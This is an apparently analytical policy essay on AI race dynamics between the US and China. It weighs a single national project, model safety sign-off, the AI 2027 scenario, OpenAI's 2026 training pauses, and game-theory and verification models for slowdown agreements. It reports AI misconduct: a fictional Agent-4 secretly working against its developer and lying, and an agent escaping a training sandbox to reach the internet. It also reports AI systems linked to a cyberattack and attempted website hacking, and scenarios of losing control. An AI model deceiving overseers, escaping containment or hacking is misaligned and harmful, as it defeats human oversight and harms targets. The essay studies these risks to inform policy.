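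The project's engineers would know how hard the work was but might not be cleared to see intelligence about China. The intelligence analysts would see the reports but might not know enough about the project to interpret them. Secrecy rules caused the same problem for analysts in the Manhattan Project. Safety staff would have the strongest reason to question the figure, but because they would also want more time, colleagues could say they were arguing for a long lead out of self-interest. People dismissed the US Army and Navy's estimates of Soviet missiles for a similar reason.

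Outsiders would find it harder to help. Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Honest mistakes would be harder to expose for the same reason. Researchers can compare American and Chinese models today because companies in both countries sell or publish them. If the American project kept its models secret, an outside group such as Epoch AI could still test the Chinese models but couldn't compare them with the American ones.

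American AI companies have their own reasons to exaggerate the Chinese threat, but they want different things, so they contradict one another in public. If they were merged into a single national project, the intelligence agencies would still be separate from it and could record dissents in a National Intelligence Estimate, as the Army and Navy once did. But those dissents would be secret, and the project's director could argue that none of the dissenters had ever built an AI system.

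### Who would declare a model safe?

Someone would also have to decide whether each new model was safe enough to use or train further. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. It wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, like those engineers make in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that AI is harder to analyse as rigorously. Someone would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

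A single national project would have fewer reasons to hurry because it would have no domestic competitors, but its officials may find it harder to refuse to approve a model. Such a refusal may make a company miss a launch, but leaders of a national project who believe that China is three months behind could see it as sacrificing the country's future.

Nobody would need to order the official to sign. Although the rule had been to ask for proof that the model was safe, a director could ask for proof that it was dangerous. Or managers could adjust the training until a warning stopped appearing, without finding out what had caused it. A delay also has more immediate consequences for the official, since everyone notices it at once, while a mistaken approval may do no visible harm for months. An official without clearance to see the intelligence on China could not question the three-month figure.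 At the R-16 launch pad, officers who knew the safety rules did not feel able to enforce them on their commander.

A written safety case can give the official some protection. When an OpenAI agent got onto the live internet during training in September 2026, the company named in its report the assumption that had failed: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). An official who can point to a broken assumption has a much easier argument to make than one who simply feels uneasy. But this works only if the people in charge have agreed beforehand to stop when an assumption fails and cannot waive the agreement later.

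### How the US defence department ranked the risks

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memo. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The memo was one of three that Hegseth's department issued that day. The law firm Holland & Knight described them in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) as an agenda for AI at wartime speed. Hegseth told officials to approach decisions about risk "as if we were at war". He listed testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

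Rivalry between teams would not necessarily fade in a state project. No commercial competitor was threatening the department, so Hegseth deliberately introduced competition. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he called for small teams to compete as AI companies do. He launched seven leading projects with monthly progress reports and gave every military department and command 30 days to name at least three more. An office would rank these additional projects by speed and impact.

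Hegseth's public text does not name China or any other rival, or estimate how close one might be. He asserted that the US military was already ahead and should build on its lead. So a government can decide to hurry without a frightening estimate of a rival's progress, and correcting such an estimate would not necessarily slow it down.

The memo is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it is about how the military should use AI, and most of the models it covers already exist, so it does not show how officials would treat a new system that might escape their control, although the uses do range from office work to choosing and attacking targets. Second, Hegseth never defined "alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is the natural reading, and reports that the US Navy later adopted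 the same ranking. But elsewhere in the memo Hegseth used "aligned" to mean consistent with the government's policies, so he may not have meant it in the technical sense.

### A fictional committee

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, shows how the pressure might affect a committee. It is about a dominant American company, OpenBrain, whose latest AI system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and is secretly working against it. The other American companies are well behind, so the pressure on OpenBrain comes mostly from DeepCent, a Chinese project two months behind.

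In the story, new clearance requirements have already weakened the opposition inside the company, because employees who sympathise with AI safety have been sidelined or fired for fear that they might leak information. Someone leaks anyway, and after a public outcry the White House sets up an oversight committee of company and government representatives.

In *AI 2027*, worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, so that work can go on at almost full speed. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

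In the ending where OpenBrain's leaders continue, they make some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In the other ending, they bring in several dozen outside researchers, who find proof that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. Here too, safety measures set the project back, since OpenBrain's next model is less capable and DeepCent starts to catch up.

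These votes are fictional, so they are not evidence of what a real committee would do. The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending first because its researchers found it more plausible. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not offer the slower ending as a plan. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The scenario's strength is its chain of small decisions, each made for a reason, with nobody ordering others to ignore the danger.

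In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's leaders at first argue that the American lead is too short to allow a pause. In the racing ending, the lead grows to three months and China, by then frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders now argue that the lead is too good to waste, and ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" This reversal seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2025, since Trump gave much the same reason in September 2026 for not slowing down.

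The real American AI industry looks more competitive than the fictional one in AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies now seem to be competing for the lead, and imagines two of them only a month behind OpenBrain. Merging companies that close together would remove much more domestic pressure than OpenBrain faced in the earlier scenario, which is a point in favour of a merger.

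### The case for a single authority

The best argument for a national project is that someone could stop it. When one company pauses, its competitors can carry on, and the most dangerous system may come from one of them instead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives as caught between slowing down, which could mean falling behind, and pressing ahead, which could mean losing control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. Many of these executives want governments to impose restraint because they cannot safely slow down alone. The head of a sole national project could halt all of the country's most advanced work with one order, and no American competitor would gain from it.

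A single authority could also negotiate with the foreign rival directly. No company can promise Beijing that the United States will stop, but a government in control of the only project could, and inspectors would have fewer places to check. An agreement that both countries could verify would reduce the foreign pressure, which rules for American companies cannot do by themselves.

Finally, a state project could use spies and intercepted messages to judge Chinese progress, whereas companies have to guess from published models and rumours. The project might learn that its lead was twelve months and not three. U-2 photographs calmed the US government in a similar way during the bomber gap.

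Together, these serious advantages could outweigh all the remaining pressures on a single project to hurry. But a government already has some of them without creating a single national project. In June 2026, because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). That September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

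A merger would still give the government more direct control than regulation does. Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, and a company can delay or go to court, whereas the head of a national project could see the work and stop it. But the same person could also order everyone to speed up. If that person wrongly believed that China was three months behind, the mistake would affect all of the country's most advanced work at once. With several companies, one might hurry while another was careful, though that care would help little if the careless company finished first.

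Secret intelligence can also mislead, and better evidence helps only if the person receiving it is willing to be reassured. Groves had better information than almost anyone, but he still could not rule out a German bomb until his men had found the uranium.

### OpenAI stopped despite its competitors

Advocates of a merger sometimes overstate how helpless companies are. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 while competing with Anthropic and Google at home and with Chinese companies abroad.

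The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own systems had been involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it.

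On 20 September an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI ended that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. According to Condon, the company expected to need more pauses as AI developed.

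So a developer with strong competitors can stop, even at a real sacrifice. This is evidence against the claim that only a state monopoly could pause. It is also weaker evidence against the idea that fear of a foreign rival always prevents a pause, because OpenAI was racing China too.

But the first pause lasted only two weeks, and both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Pausing for six months to review a model that had so far behaved well would be much harder. OpenAI was also under pressure to be careful. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and that an outside evaluator, Transluce, had said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that claim, but it knew outsiders were watching. A secret national project would have fewer people watching it, so its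 director might find it easier to pause than Altman did but have less reason to do so.

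## What could stop a mistaken fear from setting the pace?

Most remedies try to correct the estimate of the rival's progress, but a better estimate is rarely enough. The Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up both continued after better intelligence arrived, so a project also needs some arrangement that makes its leaders act on new intelligence. An agreement with the rival could remove much of the reason to hurry, but only if each side could trust or check on the other.

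### Checking that there is a race

*Are you really in a race?* advises people who work on AI to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint or join one. The earlier example of officials deciding whether a six-month safety review fits within their lead shows how much such a check can be worth. They see a 30% chance that the lead is three months and a 70% chance that it is twelve. Without more information, their best choice is to carry out the review, which is worth 0.85 on a scale where a safe success is worth 1. If a spy could tell them the true lead first, they would skip the review only when the lead was short, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The spy's report is therefore worth 0.09, almost half as much as removing a 20% risk of disaster.

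Some useful checks on a rival's progress don't require spies. Belfield credits the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, with deflating some of the talk of an AI race before 2022. Its researchers showed that the United States and its allies dominated the supply chain for advanced chips, and that over 85% of Chinese PhD students in America intended to stay. Such facts are better evidence of a rival's capabilities than of its aims.

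High confidence is a demanding standard that Roosevelt could not have met in October 1941. It suits AI better if haste itself could cause a catastrophe.

A government can also ask people outside the project for an estimate, since they won't lose their funding if the rival turns out to be far behind. But outsiders can be wrong too. Laurence Hyland's panel helped shrink the estimated missile gap because it changed its mind when the Soviets tested fewer missiles than it had predicted. The Team B panel of 1976, however, treated missing evidence as a bad sign. Outside estimators should therefore write down what they expect to see by a certain date and what they will conclude if they don't see it.

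Recorded dissents preserve a disagreement, but nobody has to act on them, as the US Army and Navy found when they forecast few Soviet missiles. Published scores for each agency's earlier forecasts would have let readers judge the two services by their record rather than their motives. The scores could still have misled readers, because the Navy had forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb badly.

### Secrecy and the influence of experts

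Belfield also urges caution when someone stresses secrecy, because secrecy can keep a false estimate from people who could correct it. Secrecy also appeals to those who have access. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, wrote that his clearances "had been my undoing". He thought that access to secret estimates had made him and his colleagues feel that they knew what was really going on, when they were working on the wrong problem.

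A national AI project would need some secrecy, if only to stop a rival from stealing its models. But a government can often publish a conclusion without revealing how it knows, as Roswell Gilpatric did in 1961 when he corrected the belief in a missile gap without mentioning the satellite evidence. The weakness of this remedy is that the government chooses when to use it.

Belfield also advises scientists not to give up their power too easily. One reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose. Belfield replied that experts should not campaign for a race merely because they think it is inevitable. He added that they should consider leaving if there turns out to be no race and they have no influence over the project.

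Resignations have a poor record of slowing weapons projects. Several leading physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. By Belfield's account, the government overruled them and they went on taking part. Ellsberg believed that the only person who left that programme for moral reasons was his own father, who designed factories and kept his reasons to himself. His departure had no visible effect, and neither did Joseph Rotblat's from Los Alamos.

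Experts probably have more effect when many of them speak out before a project starts. Belfield thinks AI researchers' overwhelming opposition to lethal autonomous weapons has slowed American work on them. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that asked Washington to back international work on the tools that a slowdown in AI would require.

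Researchers' influence may not last, because the more of the research AI does, the less a project would lose if they walked out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

### Making the case for hurrying again

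Replying to a reader, Belfield agreed that a sprint is probably harder to stop than to avoid. One remedy is to set a date or event at which the project's funding or special powers expire unless someone outside the project renews them. The director would then have to show that the rival was still a threat, whereas normally a critic has to show that it isn't.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 would have been an obvious occasion to review the Manhattan Project. A review might not have stopped the work, because Henry Stimson would have argued that the bomb could end the war with Japan. But he would have had to defend continuing as a new decision, with its own risks.

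Reviewers also have to ask whether they would start the same programme, at the same size, knowing what they now know. By Ellsberg's account, the officials who reviewed American missile plans in 1961 asked only whether the forces were adequate.

A frightened legislature may renew the project every time it comes up for review. The project's managers might also hurry to produce an impressive result before the review date, so the review itself would cause haste. The best time for a review is therefore early, before many people depend on the project. Belfield points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme had a large military and industrial establishment with a stake in its growth and the power to lobby for it.

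### Would both sides rather hold back?

A correct estimate does little to slow a project if the rival really is about to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rational rival would prefer not to race. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. It argues that, if so, racing would be ruinous even for the leader.

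A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leading country's data centres before that country could finish its AI system. If the rival could steal the model, it would have less need to attack, but the leading country would gain little from racing. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, they could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

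If Katzke and Futerman are right, a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning. The table gives invented values for one side, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed. The last row shows how the values change in a prisoner's dilemma, where winning alone is the best outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
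| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is better if

4*q* > 2 + *q*, which is the same as *q* > 2/3.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival would hold back. Restraint is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If officials wrongly believe the chance is 50%, restraint seems to be worth 2.0 and racing 2.5, so they race. This gives the rival good reason to race too, so the mistaken fear comes true and both sides end up with 2 instead of 4.

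In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Correcting a mistaken fear would therefore not change its choice. The two sides would need penalties or rewards large enough to make racing while the other holds back less attractive than mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic values: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side's probability of restraining is above 1/9, so they conclude that even poor verification could be good enough. But this result assumes that winning is almost as bad as losing. In the table, if racing alone were worth 3.9 instead of 3, restraint would be better only when *q* was above 95%.

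An example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

The main objection is that states may value winning more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a drawback, but the leaders who would hold that power might not. People who want to slow down may also want to win. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordination with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." China has no obvious reason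 to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind.

The evidence on Chinese policy gives some grounds for hope. If Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy, it may hold back from racing, however Americans see the payoffs, at least until the United States starts a race itself.

### What could inspectors check?

Verification would let each side rely less on guesses about the other's motives. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that foreign satellites could photograph, as the Corona satellites photographed missile sites. A shorter version of their argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), adds that intelligence agencies could monitor energy use and the movements of researchers, and that outside auditors could check how companies use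 their computing power.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that secret data centres would be difficult to detect. A government could, for example, put one inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves.

| What inspectors could check | What it could show | What it could miss |
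|---|---|---|
| Power use, heat and network traffic outside a data centre | roughly how busy the computers are | what they are working on |
| Numbers and locations of advanced chips | how much computing a country could do | smuggled chips, and better methods that need fewer of them |
| Records and computers inside a declared site | whether developers are training a new model there | work at undeclared sites |
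| Spending and the movements of researchers | whether a large effort is under way | how far it has got |

As Katzke and Futerman concede, tracking chips is a less effective means of control if developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips or to spread the training over many small sites. Chinese companies are already training strong models with fewer chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not establish. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off, which is much easier than checking what they are computing. But the same chips run chatbots and other ordinary services, so countries would lose a lot whenever verification failed.

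Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. The problem is worst for technologies that are widespread in the economy and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

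Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is therefore a poor candidate for arms control. They think superintelligence is a better one, because nobody uses it yet and a state could train it on separate computers from those its military relies on. This separation looks harder to maintain now than it did in 2024. If AI agents do much of the work of building their successors, the computers that serve customers could also be doing the research. Inspectors would then have to see what a model was working on, which would reveal far more than counting chips would.

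Ideally, inspectors would report only whether a country was keeping the agreement. Telling each side exactly how far the other had progressed might make matters worse, because in some models accurate information increases the danger when rivals are close in progress.

The methods for verifying a rival's AI work are not ready to use. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that these vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart list methods that researchers would have to start developing early for them to work later. A government that waited for a crisis to fund this research would have few working methods to offer its rival.

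The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced an official dialogue, to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). These steps might help in an emergency, but they don't let either country check how fast the other is progressing.

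### How long could cheating stay hidden?

An agreement also depends on how quickly each side would discover that the other had broken it. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a model of two AI companies. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two, and pacing means moving at that speed, level with safety research. AI is safe while it stays within what safety research can handle. Once either company goes beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

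A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. Let *λ* stand for the risk of disaster per unit of time in a race that starts level with safety, averaged in a way that allows for the risk rising as the race goes on. If both companies can see each other's progress at once, the result depends on *λ*:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain pacing, because racing is worth the risk
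- from there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing, and a race at full speed is no longer stable.

The middle range resembles the trust dilemma. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, until it releases its model. A cheat can race during that time while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it is already behind. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit.

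This limit depends heavily on the danger. In one of the paper's examples, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ and a discount rate of 3, the middle range of *λ* runs from 0.5 to 1. If the risk is constant once AI outruns safety, the companies can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when *λ* is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. They cannot tolerate even a short delay when *λ* is below the range, but can tolerate a delay of any length when it is above. In practice, the limit depends on how large the competitors believe the risk to be.

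Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies that maximise profit, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a single national project could make an agreement harder to sustain. A company has to release its models to make money, which eventually shows its rivals what it can do, but a national project with no customers could keep its best model hidden for years.

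One way to shorten the delay is to have outside evaluators work at the developer. Amodei proposes giving them ongoing access like employees have, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. A national project could use such evaluators to keep its own government informed, but they would reassure China only if China trusted them. The project's security officers would probably object to anyone China trusted.

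The model also leaves out mistaken fear, because its companies learn about each other late but always accurately. In the middle range, they sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if they see the other side cheat. Between real governments, a false report of cheating could lead one side to carry out that threat and destroy an agreement that both were keeping. Governments would need a way to investigate a suspicious report, such as a short-notice inspection, before either sped up.
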